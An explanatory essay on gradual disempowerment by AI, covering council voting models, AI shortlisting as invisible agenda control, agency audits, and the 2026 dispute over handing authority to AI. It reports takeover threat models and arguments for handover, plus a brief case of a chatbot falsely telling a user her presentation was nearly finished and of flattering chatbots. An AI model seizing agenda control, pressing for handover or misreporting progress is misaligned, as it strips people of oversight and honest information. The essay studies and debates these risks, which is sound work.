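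Four councillors who agree can still get their way. But when the councillors split three to two, the two AI members can choose the winner by voting together. If each councillor were equally likely to vote either way, a three-to-two split would occur in 20 of the 32 possible combinations of votes, or 62.5% of the time. If the AI members voted against each other, the human majority would win. The AI members' influence therefore depends heavily on whether they are copies of the same model, which the number of coalitions doesn't show.

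In the third route, agenda control, humans still cast every vote. The council has received 20 proposals for the site and asks an AI system to pick three for the councillors to vote on. The vote itself still has 10 minimal coalitions, all of them human. But suppose all five councillors would have preferred a park, and the AI left it out. They can't vote for the park, and unless they read the other 17 proposals, they won't know it was possible. If the shortlist counts as part of the decision, choosing the park takes three councillors and the AI, so none of the 10 minimal coalitions for the park is all human.

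| Arrangement | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | All-human coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people, after two lose their seats | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Five people and two AI members | 35 | 4 | 5 |
| Five people with an AI shortlist, counting only the vote | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Five people with an AI shortlist, counting the whole process | 10 | 4 | 0 |

In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" for this reason. Clerks and civil servants have always had some of this power, and councils limit it by letting members add items to the agenda. The same rule would help here, but only if the councillors still had the time and knowledge to review the rejected proposals.

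Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state for the erosion of agency, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The council would reach this state if one AI system could settle every question on its own. Boudreaux expects such a state to be hard to leave, partly because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back.

On its own, the condition covers some arrangements that nobody would call disempowerment. If the five councillors could act only when they all agreed, the council would also have just one minimal coalition, made up of all five. The condition therefore needs the measure of membership, which has to record more than whether the members are human. If three generals ran a country by unanimous agreement, their coalition would also be all human, but everyone else would have lost their say.

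### Would owners and voters keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that wages might disappear but argues that most of the money would still go to people. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn money, governments can tax most of it away. Owners could use AI to invest for them, and their spending would still decide which films and songs succeed. The notes conclude that a small group of people would probably end up with the power, and that it is hard to see how presidents and heads of AI companies could lose it too. They offer a rough guess that, if developers solve alignment, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

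This objection offers little comfort to most people, because someone with no capital or political office would lose her influence whether it went to a machine or to a billionaire. But it matters for policy, because a society worried about a human elite would look first to competition law, wider ownership and limits on executive power.

Owners might not keep control either. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Wiblin in a podcast interview that the English aristocracy owned all the land before the Industrial Revolution but missed out on most of the new wealth. He also points to absolute monarchs who became figureheads. The aristocrats are the better comparison because they lost ground mainly as other people grew rich faster. English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which is closer to a violent takeover than a gradual one. Property also depends on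 courts and police enforcing it. A worker who loses her savings today can still earn a living, but someone whose labour has no market value could not.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, makes the political version of the objection. It replies to the worry about disempowerment that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. But Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Qureshi that laws, elections and the right to strike might all survive on paper yet no longer restrain an elite that doesn't need other people's labour.

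These powers would probably not fail at the same time. Strikes would weaken early, because they work only while the employer needs the strikers. Elections work as long as officials, courts and soldiers carry out the result, and they might do so long after most other jobs had disappeared. Voters still have economic leverage and could use it to write rules in advance, which is why *Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive.

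### Would people notice and resist?

If AI systems were truthful and loyal, they could make citizens more powerful. An AI adviser could read a long housing bill and tell a tenant how it would affect her rent. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests could solve many problems of oversight. Leaders would also have honest advisers who could warn them if they were about to lose control. The notes also predict that the countries and companies leading in AI will be able to reach an agreement, since there are only a few of them.

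In an online discussion, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replies that loyal advisers might not be enough. In the author's example, several neighbouring states in an arms race each have a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also compete to be the first to make an irreversible threat, or advise against a complicated treaty because a cleverer rival could exploit it. The author is unsure which is more likely, and says it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, an essay that treats competition as the main cause of disempowerment, also sees both possibilities. AI could help countries check that others are keeping an agreement without exposing their secrets, or it could defeat the checks they use now.

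It also matters whose interests the systems serve. If a ministry's AI serves the ministry, a citizen with a weaker AI may be no better placed than before. And people may not want honest advice. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticises the disempowerment scenario but tries to construct its most plausible version, in which there are about 20 leading AI developers and hundreds of companies selling products based on their models. Customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and they treat warnings from users of more truthful systems as attacks. People in this version could have resisted, but too few wanted to.

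Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks stories like this leave out most of what people do when technology threatens them. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each loss worse, but little that would slow it. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, so that some trends stall or reverse. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

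Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and their freight-company example shows why it might fail, since each company may dislike where things are going and still be unable to stop alone. Their argument should still account for resistance, even if it is likely to be difficult, and Jedlička is right that a smooth decline with no serious opposition is unlikely. The alternative may not be better, because Jedlička expects major social conflict, possibly before AI is capable of what people fear.

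### From a model to evidence

Researchers can use a model to define what an erosion of collective power would look like, but they would have to examine real decisions to find out whether it is happening. They would need to record who votes, who draws up the options and who could overturn the result. Evidence on how much people already delegate to AI, and how easily they could take decisions back, would help them judge whether dependence could become irreversible.

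Kulveit and colleagues suggest some metrics for society as a whole, including the share of economic output that AI produces, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. Some of these would be hard to interpret. For example, laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that developers and governments test how AI systems affect human decision-making, as they already test for dangerous capabilities. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as warfare and critical infrastructure. On the seven-member committee, for example, a rule could require every winning majority to include at least three people. This would rule out the 10 coalitions in which two councillors and two AI members outvote the other three councillors. But the AI members could still block a decision when the councillors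 were split, and the rule would not limit the influence of an AI that draws up the shortlist.

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux says the team is developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess what each new model might do to human decision-making. Boudreaux's warning signs include how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The trend matters more than any single figure, because each step can be reasonable in itself.

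Such an audit would be difficult, partly because the override rate is hard to interpret. If councillors rejected 20% of an AI's recommendations one year and 5% the next, they might have stopped checking, or the AI might have improved. An auditor could tell the difference by planting known mistakes and counting how many the councillors caught. Auditing one council at a time would still miss part of the problem, because a hundred councils could each pass while the same AI system wrote all their shortlists.

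## The case that the concerns are overstated

Sceptics can accept that people will rely heavily on AI and still doubt that this will leave them worse off. Critics also predicted decline when earlier generations began relying on new tools, and those predictions now seem hard to take seriously.

### Earlier alarms

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, when an Egyptian god offers writing to humanity, King Thamus objects that learners "will appear to be omniscient and will generally know nothing" (in the translation quoted in The Baffler's *Think Nothing of It*). In the eighteenth century, critics worried that novels were addictive and encouraged immoral behaviour. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking.

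Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, points out that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play. She describes a cycle that repeats with each new technology. People start to worry as it becomes popular, often assuming that it affects everyone in the same way and that society cannot steer it. Politicians win attention by sharing the worry, then hand the problem to scientists. The scientists have no theory from the previous technology to build on, so they begin again with very broad questions, such as whether social media causes depression. Before they reach useful answers, a newer technology arrives and people start to worry about that instead.

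In the 1950s, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's maladjustment, and his work helped bring in laws restricting them. Teenage aggression continued, and later critics blamed it on video games. Given this record, widespread alarm about a technology is poor evidence that the technology is harmful.

However, Orben's account also explains why old alarms are poor evidence that new technologies are safe. She argues that panics usually end because people find something newer to worry about, and seldom because research has settled the question. Some of the old predictions were probably correct. Few people can now recite a long epic from memory, and someone who always uses a calculator gets little practice at long division. Most people think these losses were worth it, but that doesn't mean losing other skills would be.

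Orben still thinks it is only a matter of time before someone invents a seriously harmful technology. She draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects become clear, society has adapted to it so thoroughly that changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge therefore preferred technologies that are flexible and easy to correct. Someone who finds most technology panics silly could still follow this advice with AI, for example by paying more to keep several suppliers in business.

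### The Google effect

The closest recent precedent is the worry that search engines damage memory. In 2011 the psychologists Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published four experiments in *Science*. In the first, participants answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colour of words on a screen. After hard questions they were especially slow with words such as "Google", which suggested that they were already thinking about looking up the answer. The paper also reported that people remembered less information when they expected to have access to it later, but were better at remembering where to find it. According to The Hechinger Report, popular articles followed, and people debated whether everyone would suffer from "digital amnesia".

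The colour-naming result did not replicate. Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017, as part of a project that retested 21 findings from *Nature* and *Science*, and published the results in 2018. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, gives a p-value of 0.26 for the first round and 0.45 for both rounds together. If there were no real effect, differences at least as large as theirs would turn up about 26% and 45% of the time, and researchers usually look for a figure below 5%.

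Sparrow objected that the new version had shown participants the same words repeatedly and had used computer terms from 2006, when she ran the original. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* describes a second attempt in Berlin in 2019 that used each word only once and replaced the old terms with ones such as "WhatsApp". The researchers analysed data from 89 participants and found the results five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. They also noticed that one of the original paper's main results was based on only four words ("Google", "Yahoo", "Target" and "Nike"), which makes a chance finding more likely.

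Both replications repeated only the first of the four experiments, which measured reaction times, so they did not test the finding about memory. That finding has held up better in later studies. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, gave participants trivia statements on a computer that either saved or deleted them. People remembered the saved statements less well if a practice round had shown them that saving was reliable, but not if it had shown that saving was unreliable. *Cognitive offloading reduces internal memory processing* (2026) found something similar with word lists. Children aged 10 and 11, and adults, recalled fewer words if they had expected to have a written list, and reported using fewer memorising techniques.

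The broadest review, *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), is less informative than its size suggests. It combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants, and found a moderate average effect. But that average is hard to interpret because it pools very different outcomes, including brain activity and people's confidence in their own memories, and because the individual results ranged from a moderately large effect in the opposite direction to an implausibly large one in the expected direction.

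The experiments therefore support the modest claim that people put less effort into memorising something when they trust a tool to keep it for them. This is usually sensible. None of these experiments shows that people's capacity to remember has declined, so the sceptics are right on the main point about search engines.

The finding about reliability is less reassuring for AI. If people offload only what they trust a tool to handle, they will probably offload more as AI improves. They can also offload reasoning to it. *The extended hollowed mind* argues that comparisons with calculators and search engines hold for procedures and looking things up, but not when a tool can also weigh evidence and build an argument. A student who searches for the date of a treaty still has to work out why the treaty failed, but a chatbot can do that for her too.

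### Minds that extend into tools

Some philosophers would object that this draws the line between the student and her tools in the wrong place. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that a person's mind can include parts of their surroundings when those parts play an active role in their thinking.

In their best-known example, two people want to visit a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes useful facts, then walks there too. In a passage reprinted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*, Clark and Chalmers say the notebook "plays for Otto the same role that memory plays for Inga". If Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind, then Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. Gertler explains that they would say much the same about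 a calculator that someone keeps clipped to her at all times and uses consistently.

If they are right, it is odd that many studies of AI and skill test people without the tool. Testing what Otto knows without his notebook would be a little like testing what Inga knows without part of her brain. In their view, what matters is how well the person thinks with the tool. Andy Clark returned to this theme in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), which calls it "our basic nature" to build thinking systems that include non-biological parts. He says recognising this should change how people think about both the threats and the promises of AI.

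But the theory can make dependence look more serious. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, a thief who takes it has done something like injure his brain, and someone who secretly changes an entry has tampered with his beliefs. Otto owns his notebook, but a company can alter a chatbot overnight, raise its price or withdraw it, so anyone who counts a chatbot as part of their mind should care a great deal about who controls it.

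The example also doesn't cover all the cases the sceptic needs it to. Otto wrote the address down himself, so it is natural to say that he already believed it. Suppose he instead asks a chatbot whether to forgive his brother, a question he has never managed to think through, and agrees when it recommends forgiveness. He was not looking up a belief he already held, so the comparison with Inga's memory does not apply.

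Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for this middle ground between work that a person directs from within and thinking that a tool merely extends. A poem that someone writes by accepting, rejecting and adjusting a chatbot's suggestions is partly her own creation, but the suggestions also helped determine what it became. Whether she has gained from this depends on how much she still decides herself, which cannot be known in advance from the extended mind theory.

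### Depending on strangers

People also extend their abilities by relying on each other. A nurse in a modern city can do far less for herself than a subsistence farmer can. She does not grow her own food or purify her own water, and she could not repair the lift in her building. She depends on thousands of people she will never meet and whose work she couldn't check.

Yet the nurse has more control over her life than the farmer. She could spend years learning to nurse because other people were baking bread and laying pipes. And since there are plenty of bakers and plumbers, none of them can tell her how to live. The farmer depends on fewer people, but if one of them owns her land, she may have to do what he says. Dependence on many strangers has made people freer, and a sceptic can reasonably ask why dependence on AI would be different.

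One difference is that the strangers need the nurse too. Suppose her work is worth £200 a day to her hospital, and another hospital would pay her £150. Her wage will probably settle between these figures, and she can push it up by threatening to leave. Now suppose a machine can do the same work for £20. Neither hospital has a financial reason to pay her more than that, so her threat no longer works. She still depends on others for food, water and medical care as much as before, but they no longer depend on her. Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss across the whole economy.

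The division of labour also keeps skills among people. A nurse may never learn to bake, but bakers still know how, and they can train apprentices or explain to an inspector what has gone wrong at a factory. If AI systems did all the baking, there might eventually be nobody left who knew how. A society of specialists can understand and repair nearly everything it depends on, even though no individual can, and it would lose that ability if it handed all of these specialisms over to AI.

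Sceptics can answer the point about bargaining by noting that children and retired people already depend on workers who don't need their labour. In rich countries most of them live reasonably well, and retired people have considerable political influence. But parents look after their children, and most workers want the pension system to survive until they retire. Both groups are safe largely because people who still have economic power have reasons to support them. If nearly everyone became economically unnecessary at once, people would have to rely on their votes and on the goodwill of whoever owned the machines.

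### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly, which would give society time to deal with these problems. They describe AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and reject the view that it is an autonomous superintelligence. Thompson points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that this does not mean they think AI is unimportant.

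Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them. In a presentation of their essay, Narayanan uses large language models as an example of invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Adoption starts when people use such products to make simple apps, and goes further as they change how they do things. Each step takes time. A model might learn to read X-rays well in a few months, but a hospital still has to test it, train staff to use it, and work out who is liable for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical and other consequential work to lag decades behind what AI can do, because organisations and regulators limit how fast it can happen. They also warn that high scores on benchmarks and exams measure progress in methods and are a poor guide to economic impact.

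If they are right, people will have many chances to notice a loss of control and correct it. The freight companies in the last section could drop human approval quickly because nothing stopped them, but a bank or an airline has to satisfy a regulator first.

The essay's main prediction is about adoption, so the rapid improvement in models since it appeared does not refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They asked how good someone's evidence could have been if one product changed their view of where AI is heading. The same question applies to anyone who abandons the essay's view because of one impressive release. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that rival worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold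 them, which is a reason to look for evidence about adoption. So far, AI has displaced jobs more slowly than many people expected, as the essay's view would predict.

Critics of the essay tend to focus on how capable AI will become. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), for example, stresses how much superintelligent AI could change. It also says the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but even if that is correct, it is not evidence that the essay is wrong.

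A more basic weakness of the essay, as an answer to worries about dependence, is that slow change can still end in complete dependence. Electricity took decades to spread, and rich countries now cannot function without it. If a government handed 5% of its remaining human decisions to AI each year, no single year would look dramatic, but people would make only about 36% of the decisions they make now after 20 years, and about 13% after 40. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process, so evidence that change is gradual does not count against their argument. The outcome depends on whether people use the extra time to keep the ability to reverse course. They have kept control of electricity partly because engineers understand the grid and can repair it.

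Institutional limits on how fast AI is adopted also do little to slow personal use, since nobody needs a regulator's permission to ask a chatbot for advice about a divorce. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a better answer to fears about AI in hospitals and armies than about personal use.

### What daily users report

Many heavy chatbot users say they have become more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people aged 18 to 65 in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. The main participants all used a chatbot every day, and 40 of the 51 mainly used ChatGPT. They first recorded short videos about three notable experiences with AI. Researchers then visited them at home or at work for interviews of about two hours, and looked through many participants' recent chatbot conversations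 with them. In each city, four participants also did a joint interview with a friend or relative, so researchers could compare the two accounts.

The most common experience was a stronger sense of agency. Participants described gains in getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people, and finding their way through institutions. Liam (all names are pseudonyms) photographed a broken door because he didn't know what one of its parts was called, and ChatGPT identified what he needed. Koh, whose son has autism, felt better able to judge whether clinicians knew what they were doing. Charmaine thought AI had improved how she spoke and wrote at work, earning her more respect from male colleagues and higher pay.

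These gains mattered more to people than mistakes did. Rhonda, who runs a small business, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had helped her leave a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, caught a chatbot inventing a figure in some investment advice. He said the error didn't reduce his trust in it because he had never trusted it.

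The participants were also aware of the risk. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Valerie enjoyed longer lunches because AI had shortened her work, but didn't want to become too reliant on it. Most participants were very sceptical about AI's effects on society, yet did not plan to change how they used it. A critic who says these people are losing their agency has to explain why so many of them believe the opposite despite knowing the risk.

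Their testimony deserves weight because people are usually the best judges of whether they feel more confident, and they are unlikely to have imagined some of the benefits they describe, such as a mended door. But people can feel more capable without being so, as Beacock and colleagues recognise. They say that some of the gains may be illusory, or may leave people less able to do things later. Charmaine might have got her pay rise anyway, and nobody tested whether she now writes better without AI than she used to. In the simulation by Mitelut and colleagues, too, a person's rewards rose while her choices narrowed.

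The way the researchers chose participants also favours positive reports. If 100 people try a chatbot and only the 30 who find it helpful go on to use it every day, a study of daily users will miss the other 70. Beacock and colleagues say their small sample is not representative and cannot establish causes. Google, which makes a competing chatbot, funded the study and employs several of its authors. The interviews still deserve attention, since they contain plenty of unflattering material, but the funding is a reason to want independent studies.

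The differences between participants may be more informative than the overall pattern. People whose lives were unstable reported the largest gains. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called her chatbot her "big sister" and credited it with helping her reverse her prediabetes and get an abusive manager fired. Isaac, a young man in Singapore who already felt in control of his life, noticed no change in his sense of agency. Lila, who had long doubted her own abilities, got stuck revising work emails because she assumed ChatGPT's version was better than hers. AI may help people with little other support the most, but they may also be the most vulnerable to outages, price rises and bad advice.

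Participants rarely felt that AI gave them more influence over government, the labour market or the technology itself. Elsa, an actor and support worker in Berlin, said of AI's effects on society, "I can't stop it." This fits the idea that individuals can gain agency while people collectively lose it. But Elsa's feeling of powerlessness does not show that she has lost power, and the same caution applies to inferring a gain in skill from Charmaine's confidence.

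### Which concerns survive

These arguments refute the claim that relying on AI is harmful in itself. That claim would apply equally to relying on writing, notebooks and plumbers, and it leaves out how AI helps people like Koh. A critic has to say which ability people are losing and why losing it would harm them.

Critics can still argue that delegating judgement differs from delegating memory or arithmetic. Otto, the man with Alzheimer's disease in "The Extended Mind", looks up facts in his notebook but decides for himself what he wants, and people who use a calculator still decide what the answer means. A chatbot can suggest both what to want and what an answer means, so the history of earlier tools gives little guidance about what happens to people who accept such suggestions every day.

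A nurse can safely depend on strangers because they also depend on her. If they stop depending on her, she will need some other way to make the people and systems she relies on take her interests into account. A chatbot may make her feel more capable without giving her that bargaining power.

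## The case for letting AI make some decisions

Sceptics expect people to stay in charge of AI, but supporters of handover think people should let AI systems make some decisions. Their main argument is that if an AI system makes life-or-death decisions better than any person, leaving those decisions to people will cause some avoidable deaths.

One argument is that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. In *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) attributes this argument to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and to others in the field. Amodei rejects the report's description of his views, but the argument is worth examining regardless of who holds it.

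Suppose drivers in one country kill 2,000 people a year, and self-driving cars would kill 500. If the country keeps human drivers for another ten years, 15,000 more people will die, many of them passengers and pedestrians. Anyone who wants human drivers to continue has to explain what justifies the extra deaths.

Some people would reject the argument however good the outcomes were. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents", and that belief can't be refuted with crash statistics. But even someone who cares only about outcomes needs to know which decisions the argument covers.

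### Driving and diagnosis

According to Mills, supporters of handing decisions to AI often point to self-driving cars. The evidence on injuries is strong. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, a driverless taxi company, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than expected at human drivers' crash rates in the same areas. However, the company was assessing its own product, in a few American cities with mostly mild weather. The distance was also too short to compare deaths. At the American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had fewer than one on average over the same distance.

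A low average error rate can also hide the risk of many cars making the same mistake at once. A faulty software update could introduce an error into every self-driving car overnight, whereas a million human drivers rarely make the same mistake on the same day.

Self-driving cars are still a good case for delegation. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, and the results come in quickly. People also hand over very little control. The passenger chooses where to go, legislators write the traffic laws, and a regulator can order the cars off the road.

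Some evidence from medicine suggests that AI can do better without a doctor than with one. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, then one of the best models, scored barely higher than those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, and models have improved a great deal since.

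Letting a doctor overrule an AI helps patients only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Suppose an AI misdiagnoses 50 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor overrules it 60 times, correcting 20 mistakes but replacing 40 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. Misdiagnoses rise to 70, so the patients would have been better off if the AI had decided alone. If she had instead corrected 30 mistakes and introduced 10, misdiagnoses would have fallen to 30, and removing her would have done harm. Only trials can show which case is closer to what happens in real hospitals, and the answer may change as AI improves.

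Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work, because somebody has already decided which questions to ask and which tests to run. In Sweden's MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI system took on a smaller part of the job. It sorted breast scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Radiologists found 29% more cancers this way, with 44% fewer readings, and they still decided which women to call back. The trial supports giving AI part of the work, but it did not test removing the radiologists.

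### Allocating resources and governing

Since 2018 the United Kingdom has used a formula to help decide who receives a donated liver. It is a statistical score, much simpler than modern AI, but it raises a problem that better AI would not solve. The formula estimates how much longer each patient would live with a transplant than without one, but counts only the next five years. If a transplant would give a 25-year-old another 40 years and a 60-year-old another 15, neither can score more than five, so the younger patient gets no credit for the other 35 years.

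More accurate predictions of survival cannot establish that five years is the right period to consider, or how much a patient's youth should matter. People could settle those questions in public and then let an AI find the allocation that best fits their answers.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as Mills quotes it, Amodei imagined something more ambitious, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He presented this as one possible future and said the distribution could be "derived from human values". But people disagree about whether to reward effort, talent or need, so somebody would first have to choose among them.

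Governing consists largely of such choices. A government that raises pensions may have less to spend on schools, and no statistic comparable to a crash rate can show which budget was better. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi say that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities, does not offer "the promise of truly post-human bureaucracy".

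A supporter of handing these choices to AI can reply that elected governments make them badly, often with the next election in mind. That is a good reason to let AI forecast each budget's effects, but a weaker reason to let it choose the budget, because a forecast cannot settle whether pensioners or schoolchildren should bear the loss.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that some people at Anthropic would hand over much more than driving. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills described a consensus "among some employees" that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued in public for human control of AI, and that the company trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

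Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but took a "mixed" view of letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. A second Axios article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), quoted him as saying that more autonomy for AI in such tasks was "clearly desirable in many cases" and would save lives.

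Amodei rejects the outcome argument when it is applied to governance. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question with old arguments about autocracy and said that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios told Newsweek, which published Castro's article, that it stood by its report.

In a New York Times interview in February 2026, Amodei said that where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he has said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

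In November 2024 Amodei predicted that AI systems would be leaders, "ordering humans or other AI systems around". He was talking about research, where an AI might direct people as a professor directs graduate students. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) repeated the remark without that context, which makes it sound like a prediction about society. The article also noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

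He also told CBS in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. This argument is based on competition, so it could apply even if the weapons made worse decisions than soldiers.

All these remarks are compatible with Amodei's denial if governing can be kept separate from completing tasks, but that may be difficult. Suppose a ministry lets AI assess every benefit claim, draft every regulation and propose every budget, while ministers sign whatever they receive. Each of these is a task, but together they make up most of what the ministry does.

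Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, by which Williams means giving an all-powerful AI ultimate control over humanity's future. Williams says other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit, and cites an estimate by Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Such figures depend heavily on how handover is defined, because a person could oppose it in Williams's sense and still want AI to drive every car.

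Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against handing society over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch". At a New York Times conference he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used about handing governance to AI.

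Amodei accused some rival executives, without naming them, of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans.

The charge has some merit, since the leading companies all sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. On 30 November, however, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which,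 if true, was a greater sacrifice than making a statement. But the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one did not.

Anthropic is open to a similar charge. In its stock-market filing, it said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, and that each version speeds up work on the next. Amodei says AI may need limits on building its own successors, but he has not said where to set them.

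### The silent consensus

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks much of the AI industry expects a handover without wanting one. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October, sets out his personal views, not the company's.

OpenAI executive Dean Ball said that the industry largely accepts a future in which AI surpasses human intelligence and increasingly controls companies and governing bodies (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He said this is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. Mills's report cites the phrase "silent consensus" alongside the different claim that people *should* hand over authority. Ball told Axios that some people in AI safety do think handover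 would be good, but not everyone who expects it does.

Ball says he despises the consensus. As evidence against it, he argues that if people who believed it five or ten years ago had been told what today's AI can do, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment and loss of human power than has happened. This fits the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

However, Ball's evidence bears more on how fast a handover might happen than on whether it will. Employment is also an imperfect measure of power. In the council example, where an AI picks the shortlist, all five councillors keep their jobs but can no longer choose the park.

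Ball also thinks that people can choose to use AI to expand their own abilities instead of surrendering control to it, but that "a positive vision for our institutional future" is missing. Officials who assume that AI will inevitably run their departments have little reason to design departments in which people keep authority, so the prediction may come true partly because they believed it.

But Ball concedes that he could be wrong. He thinks people may have to give up many of the basic principles of liberalism if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors. This is a large concession, because Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of competition. A manager may choose to use AI only to improve her judgement, but her choice won't last if customers leave for a cheaper firm with no managers.

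Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also opposes handover but finds every alternative either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong a word, since on this view handover is the likely result of building such systems, and people still decide whether to build them.

### The old argument for rule by the wise

Supporters of handing decisions to AI are reviving an argument at least as old as Plato. In the *Republic*, he describes a ship whose sailors fight over the helm and ignore the one person who understands navigation. He thought cities governed by people without wisdom were like that ship, and that philosophers should rule them instead.

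Handing decisions to AI has one advantage over Plato's proposal. His philosophers had no record of governing well, whereas researchers could compare an AI's decisions with those of officials in thousands of past cases. But this comparison works only where people agree on what a good result would have been. Researchers can check whether an AI would have predicted a flood, but it is harder to check whether raising taxes to pay for the flood defences would have been right.

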